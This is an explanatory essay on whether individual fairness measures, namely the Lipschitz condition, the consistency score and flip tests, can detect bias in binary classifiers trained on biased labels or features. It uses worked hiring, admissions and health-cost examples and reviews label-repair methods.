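# The case against individual fairness measures for binary classification on biased training data

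## What individual fairness measures compare and how training data becomes biased

An individual fairness measure tests whether people who are similar for the purpose of a decision receive similar decisions or scores. Critics regard such measures as unsuitable for yes-or-no classifiers trained on biased data because the similarity between people is judged from the same biased data, so a classifier can repeat an old injustice and still pass the test. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) write in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that individual fairness applied on its own may perpetuate existing inequalities if the features or the notion of similarity reflect historical or societal bias. Whether the criticism holds therefore depends largely on which biases the data contain and what a given measure takes as its input.

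### Binary classifiers

A binary classifier is a rule that assigns each person one of two outcomes, such as being granted or refused a loan. It uses features, which are recorded facts about the person, such as income, years in the current job and missed payments. To build a classifier, a developer gathers past cases with known outcomes. Each outcome, written as 1 or 0, is called a label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

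Most systems first output a score that rises with the estimated likelihood that the applicant belongs to class 1. The lender then sets a threshold and approves applicants whose score exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision, while 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that raising the threshold reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals.

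Protected attributes are features, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not discriminate. Proxies are features that are not protected themselves but carry information about a protected attribute. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) gives the example of an insurer that does not use race to set prices but does use address and smoking status, both of which may correlate strongly with race. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute from the data does little to stop a classifier from treating groups differently.

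### Three measures of individual fairness

The idea entered machine learning through Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their definition rests on two distances. The similarity metric, d(x, y), says how far apart two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for people alike in every relevant way up to 1. The other distance, D, says how far apart their treatment is. Dwork and colleagues allow a classifier M to decide partly by chance, so Mx stands for the probabilities of each outcome that M gives to person x. The Lipschitz condition requires, for every pair of people,

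D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The difference in treatment, D, must not exceed the distance between the two people. Dwork and colleagues consider two versions of D. When there are two possible outcomes, the simpler version is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) describes two college applicants, x and y, who have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school. Applicant y's family is less wealthy. The metric ignores wealth, on the judgment that it should not count in admissions, and puts the two at a distance of 0.01. A classifier trained on historical admissions data gives x a score of 0.9 and y a score of 0.7. The scores differ by 0.2, twenty times the 0.01 that the condition allows.

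The condition only limits differences between people's chances, so, as Dwork and colleagues point out, a classifier that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies it. They therefore pair the condition with a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome for each person is for the decision-maker, and look for the classifier with the lowest loss that satisfies the condition. The same metric can be used with opposite policies. For example, two advertisers may share a metric of creditworthiness while one targets people with good credit and the other targets people with poor credit.

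Later work often loosens the condition to D(Mx, My) ≤ L × d(x, y), where L is a constant. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, measure this on a finite dataset. They divide the gap in treatment by the distance for each pair of people, a ratio that would be 20 for Fleisher's pair. They then take the 99th percentile of these ratios, so that a few extreme pairs do not dominate, and count a model as individually fair if the result is at most 1.

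The consistency score, from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, compares each person with a neighbourhood instead of with everyone. In its current form it is

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where n is the number of people, ŷᵢ is the decision for person i, and the inner sum runs over that person's k nearest neighbours. It is one minus the average gap between each person's decision and the mean decision of their neighbours. Take six loan applicants so alike that each has the other five as nearest neighbours, and suppose the lender approves five and refuses one. The refused applicant's neighbours all got a yes, a gap of 1. Each approved applicant has four approved neighbours and one refused, a mean of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2. The gaps add up to 2, the average is one third, and the consistency score is about 0.67.

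The formula that Zemel and colleagues printed differs slightly because it sums the neighbours' decisions inside the bars and divides by k outside. This looks like a mistake, since with five neighbours a lender who approves everybody would score 0.2, when values near one are supposed to mean similar treatment. An older version of AIF360, a software toolkit of fairness measures, documented the printed formula. The AIF360 documentation now has the mean inside the bars, with five neighbours as the default. Users still have to choose how to measure nearness. Waller and colleagues describe the score with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature, while Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use straight-line distance.

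Meeting the Lipschitz condition locally also limits the gap that the consistency score measures between a person's score and the average of their neighbours' scores. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) prove that if every pair of people within a distance τ of each other satisfies the condition with constant c, this gap is at most c × τ for neighbours within τ. A small gap does not guarantee that the condition holds, because differences in opposite directions cancel in an average. For example, someone with a score of 0.5 whose two neighbours have scores of 0.1 and 0.9 matches their average exactly but differs from each of them by 0.4.

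A flip test requires access to the classifier. The tester changes only the protected attribute in each person's record and runs the altered record through the classifier. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2021), in *The zoo of Fairness metrics in Machine Learning*, express the result as the average change in decision, so if 3 decisions in 100 change, the result is 0.03. Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat the test as a special case of the Lipschitz condition. A person and their flipped copy differ only in the protected attribute, so a metric that leaves out that attribute puts them at distance zero, and they should receive the same treatment.

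A classifier that never receives the protected attribute gets a perfect result on the flip test, even if it uses proxies for that attribute. The test leaves a person's other features unchanged, although living as a member of another group might have changed them too. Counterfactual fairness, a causal measure, is meant to account for those changes. The similarly named *FlipTest* (2019) instead matches each person with a plausible counterpart in the other group and checks whose decision changes. It finds the matches with optimal transport, a mathematical method for mapping one population onto another with the smallest total change.

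### Why researchers proposed individual fairness

The first fairness measures in machine learning compared groups. Demographic parity, the simplest, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces individual fairness to the worry that a decision-maker could satisfy this requirement by giving positive decisions to random members of one group.

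Fleisher describes a college that vets majority applicants carefully and fills a proportionate number of minority places at random. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 40 of them qualified, and the college admits 40 from each. The 40 majority students are all qualified, but the 40 minority students will include only about 16 who are, so about 24 qualified minority applicants lose their places to unqualified ones. Demographic parity holds exactly because both groups have a 40% admission rate. The Lipschitz condition fails because a qualified majority applicant is certain of a place while an equally qualified minority applicant has a 0.4 chance, and this gap of 0.6 is too large under a metric that puts the two close together.

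Dwork and colleagues also describe how a firm might deliberately pick weak candidates from a group to build a bad track record for it and justify turning its members away later. They report that something like this apparently happens with job interviews, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether those are the best ones. Hardt and colleagues note that the same pattern can arise without bad faith when the training data contain few members of a group, because the classifier then has little basis for telling the group's qualified members from the others.

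Their own remedy was a different kind of group measure, which compares people whose labels are the same.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Uses the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The rate of positive decisions | No |
| Equal opportunity | The rate of positive decisions among people whose label is positive (the true positive rate) | Yes |
| Equalised odds | The true positive rate, and also the rate of positive decisions among people whose label is negative (the false positive rate) | Yes |

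The college fails both measures that use a label. Its true positive rate is 100% for the majority and 40% for the minority, and its false positive rates are 0% and 40%, respectively. So the original complaint applies to demographic parity but not to group measures in general, provided that somebody knows who was really qualified. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their measures avoid the need for a suitable similarity metric, which can be difficult to come up with, by relying heavily on the outcome.

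Individual and group fairness sometimes coincide. Dwork and colleagues proved that, under the Lipschitz condition (with the simpler D, and distances of at most 1), the largest possible difference between two groups' acceptance rates equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the average distance, under d, that members of one group would have to move for the two groups to overlap completely. The Lipschitz condition therefore ensures approximate demographic parity when the groups are very close together, but if they are 0.3 apart, acceptance rates can differ by 30 percentage points without any pair of people violating the condition.

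### How training data becomes biased

Zemel and colleagues wrote, in the paper that introduced the consistency score, that systems trained on historical data "will naturally inherit the past biases". These biases can enter through the labels, the features or the selection of people in the dataset. The source matters because a fairness measure may be vulnerable to bias from one of these and not from another.

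The recorded label is the outcome written in the training data, and the true label is the outcome an unbiased process would have written. Data have label bias when the two differ more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. Castelnovo and colleagues give the example of a lender who trains a classifier on loan officers' past decisions. If the officers used to refuse creditworthy applicants from one group, those applicants have the label 0 in the data, and a classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly will also reproduce the refusals.

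Feature bias occurs when measurements misstate the quality of interest differently for different groups. Suppose private coaching adds 50 points to an admissions test score without adding any ability, and students in one group can rarely afford it. Two equally able students, one coached and one not, would then have scores 50 points apart. Some admissions offices suspect this kind of bias and add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups, a practice Dwork and colleagues mention.

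Unrepresentative sampling leaves some people out of the training data. Castelnovo and colleagues observe that a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so its records hold no repayment history for anyone it refused. If it refused most applicants from one neighbourhood, the few it accepted are a poor guide to the rest. Waller and colleagues cite an Amazon recruitment tool that was biased against women, and link the bias to the small number of women the company had hired before. Even a representative sample can cause a related problem when a group is small, because a learning algorithm that minimises total errors can misclassify members of that group without adding much to the total.

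Real datasets mix these types of bias. The Amazon case looks like a sampling problem, but if earlier recruiters had also passed over good female candidates, the labels were biased too. Castelnovo and colleagues describe a harder case, which they count as historical bias, where the data accurately record a difference between men's and women's incomes that is partly due to a long history of unequal treatment. Whether this is also feature bias in the sense used here depends on what income is used to measure in the decision. Income may be a fair measure of someone's ability to repay a loan this year but a poor measure of their talent.

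None of the three individual measures needs true labels. The Lipschitz condition needs only scores and a metric, and a flip test needs only two runs of the classifier. The consistency function in AIF360 takes a table of features and one column of outcomes, which can hold either the classifier's decisions or the recorded labels, so it never compares the two. The overview table in Castelnovo and colleagues' survey lists individual fairness among the notions that don't use the label, except for some variants that define similarity by the outcome. Generalised entropy, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also class as an individual measure, does need labels. It assigns each person a benefit according to whether their decision was a true or false positive or negative, and then measures how unevenly the benefits are distributed.

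Dwork and colleagues intended the truth about people to enter their framework through the metric, d(x, y). Ideally the metric expresses "ground truth". Where that is unavailable, it should be the best approximation society can agree on, public and open to revision. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They called justifying access to such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of the framework, and where one could come from has been disputed ever since.

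## How biased labels pass a similarity test

The consistency score, the flip test and the Lipschitz condition do not use true labels. A classifier that has learned wrong labels can therefore do well on all three if it applies those labels evenly to people who are similar under the metric. Whether a particular set of biased labels passes depends on the metric.

### A hiring example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs at a firm, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past recruiters hired all 50 qualified applicants from group A, only 20 of the 50 qualified applicants from group B, and nobody who was unqualified. The true label is 1 for 100 people, but the recorded label is 1 for only 70, and all 30 wrong labels belong to qualified applicants from group B.

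The firm trains a classifier on these records using two features, qualification and neighbourhood, and leaves out group membership. All the As live in the north of the city and all the Bs in the south, so neighbourhood is a perfect proxy for group. The classifier selects an applicant if the recorded hiring rate among people with the same qualification and neighbourhood is above one half.

| Applicants | Number | Recorded hires | Recorded rate | Classifier's decision |
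|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, north (all A) | 50 | 50 | 100% | Hire |
| Qualified, south (all B) | 50 | 20 | 40% | Reject |
| Unqualified, north (all A) | 50 | 0 | 0% | Reject |
| Unqualified, south (all B) | 50 | 0 | 0% | Reject |

The classifier hires 50 As and no Bs. This is worse than what the recruiters did, because the threshold reduces a 40% chance of being hired to zero. If the recruiters had hired 26 of the 50 qualified Bs, the recorded rate would have been 52%, and the same threshold would have led the classifier to hire every qualified applicant.

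Consistency is calculated here from the gap between each applicant's decision and the mean decision for all applicants with identical features. Using only five neighbours would mean choosing among dozens of people at distance zero, and the result could depend on that choice. Applicants with identical features all get the same decision, so every gap is zero and the consistency score is 1.0. A classifier that hired all 100 qualified applicants would also score 1.0.

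The recruiters' decisions score lower than the classifier's. Among the qualified Bs the mean decision is 0.4, so the 20 whom the recruiters hired each have a gap of 0.6, and the 30 whom they rejected each have a gap of 0.4. The gaps add up to 24, or 0.12 per applicant, so the consistency score is 0.88. If the firm replaced its recruiters with the classifier, consistency would rise to 1.0, and the number of Bs hired would fall from 20 to zero.

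Even a score of 0.88 makes the recruiters look fairer than they were. The average gap among the qualified Bs is 0.48, but the other 150 applicants have no gap, which lowers the overall average. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues repeat a warning from Waller's later work that averaging can obscure individual unfairness in this way, but they keep the score because it is simple.

The classifier also gets a perfect result on the flip test, since it never receives the applicant's group.

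The Lipschitz condition is harder to satisfy. A qualified A has a chance of 1 and a qualified B has a chance of 0, so the condition holds only if the metric puts them at the maximum distance of 1. Living in the south would then have to count as much as being unqualified. At a distance of 0.3, the condition would fail. The consistency score does not detect the bias, however little weight the metric gives to neighbourhood, because each applicant has 49 others with identical features and so their nearest neighbours all live in the same part of the city.

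### The proxy inside the metric

The proxy does not have to be perfect. Suppose that neighbourhood matches group for only 90% of applicants, and that the recruiters treated Bs equally badly wherever they lived. The qualified applicants in the north are now 45 As and 5 Bs, and the recruiters hired 47 of these 50. The qualified applicants in the south are 5 As and 45 Bs, and the recruiters hired 23 of them, or 46%. The classifier hires everyone qualified in the north and rejects everyone in the south, and consistency is still 1.0. The classifier hires all the qualified applicants only when the match falls below about 83%, because the recorded hiring rate for qualified applicants in the south then rises above one half.

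If similarity in the perfect-proxy case depends only on qualification, the 100 qualified applicants become one another's neighbours. The classifier hires half of them, so each has a gap of 0.5. The gaps add up to 50, and consistency drops to 0.75.

| Decisions | Consistency if neighbourhood counts | Consistency on qualification alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters (50 As, 20 Bs) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Classifier (50 As, no Bs) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
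| Everyone qualified (50 As, 50 Bs) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the metric includes neighbourhood, the classifier looks better than the recruiters and as good as a fair employer. Removing neighbourhood puts the three sets of decisions in the right order, although the labels are just as biased.

*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) states that a classifier that is fair for a list of similar pairs remains fair when pairs are removed from the list, which explains the difference. On qualification alone, the 100 qualified applicants form 4,950 similar pairs. Adding neighbourhood to the metric removes the 2,500 pairs that match a qualified A with a qualified B. The classifier treats the two people differently in all of those pairs and identically in the remaining 2,450.

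Biased labels alone are therefore not enough to make the consistency score fail. The similarity metric must also contain a proxy for group or some other distortion, such as a test that understates one group's qualifications, and the classifier must have information about group. A classifier trained on qualification alone would have hired every qualified applicant, because 70% of them were recorded as hired.

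Critics sometimes argue from biased labels that similarity is hard to define, without showing that the bias also affects the features the metric uses. One example is a 2020 *Nature* comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. It considers two people who differ only in sexual orientation and should see the same job advertisements. One in five people from sexual or gender minorities report discrimination in hiring, promotion and pay, so the training data are probably distorted, and Kusner and Loftus conclude that similarity is hard to define. In the hiring example, the labels are badly distorted, yet similarity is easy to define because everyone knows who is qualified. Kusner and Loftus's conclusion follows only if discrimination has also affected the features, which is plausible in their case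 because someone whom employers passed over will have a thinner work history.

### Repairing labels by neighbour agreement

Some researchers use individual fairness to correct the training data before training a classifier. *iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2023) changes labels until similar people mostly have the same one. It starts from a list of similar pairs and gives more similar pairs a higher weight. The total error is the sum of the weights of all similar pairs with different labels. The user sets a limit on this error, and the method looks for the smallest number of label changes that meets it. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so they compute a close approximation.

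They justify the changes with a strong assumption: "we consider any label that reduces individual fairness as biased". In the hiring example, this assumption can increase the number of wrong labels. Suppose the firm allows no violations and counts people as similar only if their features are identical. If neighbourhood is one of those features, the only violations are among the qualified Bs, where 20 hires and 30 rejections form 600 conflicting pairs. The repair that changes the fewest labels turns the 20 hires into rejections. The repaired data then contain 50 wrong labels instead of 30, and no B has a positive label.

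If similarity rests on qualification alone, the 30 rejected Bs are in the same cluster as 70 people the recruiters hired. The repair that changes the fewest labels turns the 30 rejections into hires, which restores every true label. If the metric also includes neighbourhood, the same algorithm completes the bias instead of removing it.

Even with a good metric, the repair can produce wrong labels, because it gives similar people the label that most of them already have. If the recruiters had hired only 25 of the qualified As, they would have hired 45 of the 100 qualified applicants. The repair that changes the fewest labels would then reject all 100. Similar people would have identical labels, but every qualified applicant's label would be wrong.

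Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets: criminal records for predicting reoffending, credit records, and Adult, which contains 45,222 US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In their main experiments, they left protected attributes such as gender and race out of the distance but kept the other features, which could include proxies for those attributes. As the method changed more labels, consistency rose and accuracy fell.

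Another experiment on the census data used a stricter distance, built only from features that do not correlate with the protected attributes. Consistency on new cases rose from 0.917 to 0.955, and accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.853. Zhang and colleagues also changed gender and race in the test records and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same, which rose only from 0.919 to 0.931. SenSR, a method that alters the training procedure to make predictions less sensitive to such changes, reached 0.990 but had a lower accuracy of 0.836.

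The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the repairs were right, because accuracy measures agreement with the recorded labels. In the hiring example, a classifier trained after the harmful repair agrees with 180 of the 200 recorded labels, while one trained after the correct repair agrees with 170. The census labels also record what people earned, so changing one replaces a fact about a person with the majority outcome among people like them. Zhang and colleagues judged success by accuracy and consistency, and do not believe the method in its current form can directly support group fairness.

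Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, delete suspect training examples instead of changing their labels. They first train a model on all the data. Next they generate pairs of artificial people who differ only in the protected attribute, as in a flip test, and collect the pairs that get different predictions. In each of these pairs, they assume the model was unfair to the person whose prediction it was less confident about. They use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, to rank the examples by how much they contributed to the unfair predictions. They remove the highest-ranked examples, 1% of the data at a time, until the share of pairs with different predictions stops falling.

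An example of the procedure uses seven invented loan decisions. In one, a Black applicant with a high income was refused a loan, although every white applicant in that income range got one. A model trained on all seven decisions treated the two members of a pair differently in 181 of 700 artificial pairs. After the procedure removed the refusal, this happened in only one pair.

The main evaluation covered eight tasks from six real datasets, with 240 training runs for each. The table compares the runs with the least individual discrimination, which is the share of artificial pairs that got different predictions. Disparity is the gap in positive decisions between groups.

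| Average over eight tasks | Individual discrimination | Accuracy | Disparity between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the training data | 4.7% | 81% | 21 points |
| Protected attribute dropped | 0% | 85% | 13 points |
| Suspect examples removed | 0% | 87% | 13 points |

Verma and colleagues write that their method always reduces disparity, but in their results disparity rose in three of the eight tasks. Disparity between men and women rose from 1.6 to 9.8 points in German credit data and from 15 to 25 points in student exam data. Disparity between racial groups rose from 21 to 25 points in data on reoffending. On average, dropping the protected attribute reduced disparity as much as their method did.

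That is unsurprising, since the artificial pairs, like a flip test, cannot detect that a model relies on proxies. In the hiring example, the method would find no unfair predictions and leave all 30 wrong labels in place. Verma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a model can use zip codes as a stand-in for race.

Their accuracy figures also need care. They used the same procedure to remove suspect examples from the test data before measuring accuracy. Their reason is sound, since nobody wants a model that predicts biased decisions well. But the figures show an improvement only if the removed examples were the biased ones, which the experiment needed to test.

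A more cautious approach is to leave the labels alone and check whether a decision would hold even if some of them were wrong. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, do this for classifiers that decide each case by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They assume that someone may have systematically mislabelled members of a protected minority, and try to prove that the result for a given person is still fair. They succeeded for many test cases across six datasets.

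In the hiring example, a vote among the 50 qualified people in the south gives 20 hires and 30 rejections. If six of those rejections were mistakes, the majority would switch to hiring, so the rejection would fail a check that allowed for six mistakes. The check would work even if the similarity metric included neighbourhood, but it requires somebody to suspect in advance that this group's labels are wrong.

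### Tying similar treatment to the recorded label

Another line of work adds the label to the definition of individual fairness. Li, Wu and Su, in *Accurate Fairness* (2023), start from the complaint that a classifier can treat similar people alike and still be wrong about all of them. Take a person with ordinary features x, protected attributes a and recorded label y. Their definition requires, for every possible value a′ of the protected attributes,

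D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K × d((x, a), (x, a′)),

where f is the classifier and K is a constant. For the person themselves, a′ equals a and the distance is zero, so the prediction must match the label exactly. For a counterpart who differs only in the protected attributes, the prediction must stay close to that same label.

Li, Wu and Su call y the ground truth, but in practice it is the label in the dataset. This usage is common. For example, the survey by Waller and colleagues defines y as the person's "true label" in the training data. If the labels are biased, the definition requires the classifier to reproduce the bias. A qualified B whom the recruiters turned away has the label 0, so a classifier that satisfies the definition must reject both that person and an A with the same qualification and neighbourhood.

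The measure can even give the biased classifier a higher score. Li, Wu and Su report a true fair rate, which is the share of people whose own prediction and all their counterparts' predictions match the recorded label. Neither classifier in the hiring example uses group, so counterparts always get the same decision and the true fair rate equals agreement with the recorded labels. The classifier that hires no Bs scores 0.90, and the one that hires everyone qualified scores 0.85. Taking neighbourhood out of the metric would not help, because the error is in the recorded labels.

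Li, Wu and Su concede in their introduction that the ground truth may favour privileged applicants because of historical practices, and that accurate predictions would then reflect or even exaggerate the discrimination. But their training method copies each person once for every value of the protected attributes and gives all the copies the original label.

They tested it on the census data, German credit records and data on reoffending. For neural networks, the average true fair rate rose from 0.827 to 0.867. The average gap in positive decisions between groups went from 0.105 to 0.111, well within the variation between runs. In the dataset enlarged with the artificial copies, the gap fell from 0.045 to 0.003. The copies make the groups identical in every feature except the protected attributes, so this drop shows that the classifier had almost stopped using those attributes directly. It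 reveals little about the real groups, whose other features also differ.

*Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to records with small deliberate alterations. It also requires similar people's predictions to match the dataset's label, so its version has the same problem.

### Health costs as a label for need

A well-documented case of biased labels comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and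 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. The cost figures were accurate, but they understated Black patients' needs when used as a label for need.

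The algorithm predicted its label well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias.

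The developers had excluded race from the features, so the algorithm would have passed a flip test on race. Its consistency score would have depended on the similarity metric. The features came from insurance claims and included detailed past costs, which are distorted in the same way as the label. A metric built from these features would tend to treat a very sick patient who had received little care as similar to a healthier patient who had received more, so giving the two similar scores would look fair. A metric based on the number of chronic conditions would compare equally sick patients and could reveal that Black patients received lower scores.

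Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models that differed only in the label, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, adding a prediction of chronic illnesses to the original model reduced the racial bias by 84%.

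## How biased features distort who counts as similar

In the health-care algorithm, past costs distorted both the label and the features, so the algorithm predicted the wrong thing and had a poor basis for judging which patients were alike. Feature bias can cause unfair decisions even when every label is correct. If a test understates one group's ability, a similarity metric based on its scores will treat equally able people from different groups as different, and some people of different ability as alike.

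### Construct space and observed space

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know about people from what the data record. Its framework has three spaces, each with its own distance measure. Construct space describes people by the qualities that matter for the decision, and its distances are correct by definition. Observed space describes the same people by the measured data. Decision space contains the possible outcomes. For example, a college might want students with grit, which nobody can observe directly, and use a survey about perseverance instead. An employer might want knowledge of the job but have data only on years of experience.

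Whether similar people receive similar decisions depends on both how their features are measured and the decision rule applied to those measurements. A consistency score calculated from the data tests only the decision rule.

Dwork and colleagues wanted a metric that ideally expresses the truth about people. Friedler and colleagues place this metric in construct space and add that nobody can know it without assuming something about how the measurements relate to the construct. The criticism therefore applies less to the Lipschitz condition than to the common practice of using distances between records as d(x, y).

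Somebody also has to choose which construct the features should measure. One college might want applicants who are high achievers when they apply, while another might want applicants with innate potential, regardless of upbringing. The same test score could be an accurate measure of achievement but a biased measure of potential.

### When the data are accurate

Individual fairness in the data does guarantee fairness between people if the measurements are good enough. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". They define the distortion of a measurement as the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people:

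distortion = max | d_construct(x, y) − d_observed(x, y) |.

The assumption holds if the distortion is very small, such as 0.01. The paper calls a decision process fair if any two people within a distance ε of each other in construct space receive decisions within ε′ of each other.

The proof adds up the errors. Suppose the measurement changes any distance by at most m, and the decision rule by at most r. Two people who are ε apart in construct space are then at most ε + m apart in the data, so their decisions are at most ε + m + r apart. If ε is 0.02 and both errors are 0.01, the decisions differ by at most 0.04. This bound holds for scores and probabilities, but the same paper proves that it fails for yes-or-no decisions.

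Friedler and colleagues require the decision rule to preserve distances, so it must also treat dissimilar people differently. The University of Washington lecture notes *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2020) point out that keeping similar people close together is a weaker requirement. The Lipschitz condition is enough for the guarantee because it ensures that decisions are no further apart than the records, which gives a limit of ε + m.

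When the measurement error m is as large as 0.3, two equally qualified people can have chances of admission that differ by 0.3. The individual fairness guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, so a small bias in the features does not make the measure useless.

### A test that reads low for one group

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true skill is at least 60. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 20 at each of the skill levels 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The entrance test is accurate for group A but scores everyone in group B 10 points too low. The table compares a cutoff score of 60 with a graded rule that admits each applicant with probability p = (score − 40)/30.

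| True skill | Score of As | Score of Bs | Cutoff: As | Cutoff: Bs | Graded rule: As | Graded rule: Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | Reject | Reject | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 55 | 55 | 45 | Reject | Reject | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | Admit | Reject | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 65 | 65 | 55 | Admit | Reject | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | Admit | Admit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With the cutoff, the college admits 60 As and 20 Bs. It rejects 40 Bs who are as skilled as As it admits. But people with the same score always get the same decision, and every applicant shares a score with at least 19 others, so consistency with five neighbours is 1.0. If the college knew everyone's true skill and compared each person with all the others at that level, the same decisions would have a consistency of 0.80, because it admits only half of the people whose skill is 60 or 65.

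Correct labels would not prevent this. Suppose the college has accurate records of which past applicants were qualified, and trains a classifier that uses only the test score and admits people if more than half of past applicants with that score were qualified. At scores of 50 and 55, all the Bs are qualified and none of the As are, so the rate is exactly one half and the classifier rejects everyone with those scores, which puts the cutoff at 60 again. If there were slightly more Bs, the rate would rise above one half and the cutoff would fall to 50. The college would then admit all the As, including the 40% who are unqualified, but only the 60% of Bs who are qualified. In both cases, the two groups' admission rates differ by 40 percentage points.

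The graded rule avoids sudden jumps but still treats equally skilled people differently. At every skill level, a B's chance of admission is one third lower in absolute terms than an A's. For a general linear rule with slope L, and a test that reads δ points low for one group, the chances of an A and a B with the same skill s are

p_A = a + L × s and p_B = a + L × (s − δ),

where a is a constant. The difference is Lδ. In the example, L is 1/30 and δ is 10, so the gap is 1/3.

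Comparing scores cannot reveal this gap. For every pair of applicants, the difference in their chances is exactly L times the difference in their scores, so the rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L. The condition still limits the gap between equally skilled people to at most Lδ under any rule that satisfies it, linear or not. A college could halve the gap by halving the slope, but this would also halve the difference in chances between strong and weak applicants within each group.

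### Structural bias and the counterexample

Any two As, or any two Bs, are as far apart in score as they are in skill, but the test moves the groups 10 points apart. Friedler and colleagues measure this pattern with group skew, the change in distances between groups divided by the average change in distances within each group. Structural bias exists when the skew between construct space and observed space exceeds a chosen threshold.

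In the test example, the denominator is zero. Friedler and colleagues handle such cases by shifting each person slightly at random before calculating the ratio, which makes it very large instead of undefined. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, consider this approach harder to compute and reason about than their own, which compares only the rates of positive decisions. Calculating the skew also requires distances in construct space, so no one can tell from the data alone whether structural bias exists.

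Friedler and colleagues use a counterexample to argue that individual fairness produces discrimination when structural bias is present. In it, two groups differ in the relevant quality, and the measurement widens the gap between them without changing the pattern of performance within either group. A rule that preserves distances in the data then gives the stronger group better decisions than its real advantage justifies. Suppose the Bs are on average 5 points less skilled than the As, and the test lowers the Bs' scores by another 10 points. A rule that adds 2.5 percentage points to an applicant's chance for each point of score puts the groups' average chances 37.5 percentage points apart. The difference in skill accounts for only 12.5 of those percentage points.

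The counterexample depends on the direction of the error. If the test read 5 points high for the Bs, the groups would have the same average score, and the same rule would treat the Bs better than their skill justifies. The counterexample also depends on the requirement to preserve distances. A rule that gives everyone a 50% chance does not preserve distances, but it satisfies the Lipschitz condition and creates no gap between the groups.

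Friedler and colleagues say that the result holds whether or not the groups are equal in construct space, but their counterexample covers only unequal groups. The entrance test covers equal groups. Together, the two cases show that a rule can be individually fair in the data and still discriminate. They don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that such rules are discriminatory whenever structural bias is present. The paper's alternative, a group measure, itself assumes that the groups are equal in construct space.

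### How large a gap the condition permits

Dwork and colleagues proved that the discrimination the Lipschitz condition allows, measured as the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, cannot exceed the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the average distance that members of one group must move to match the other.

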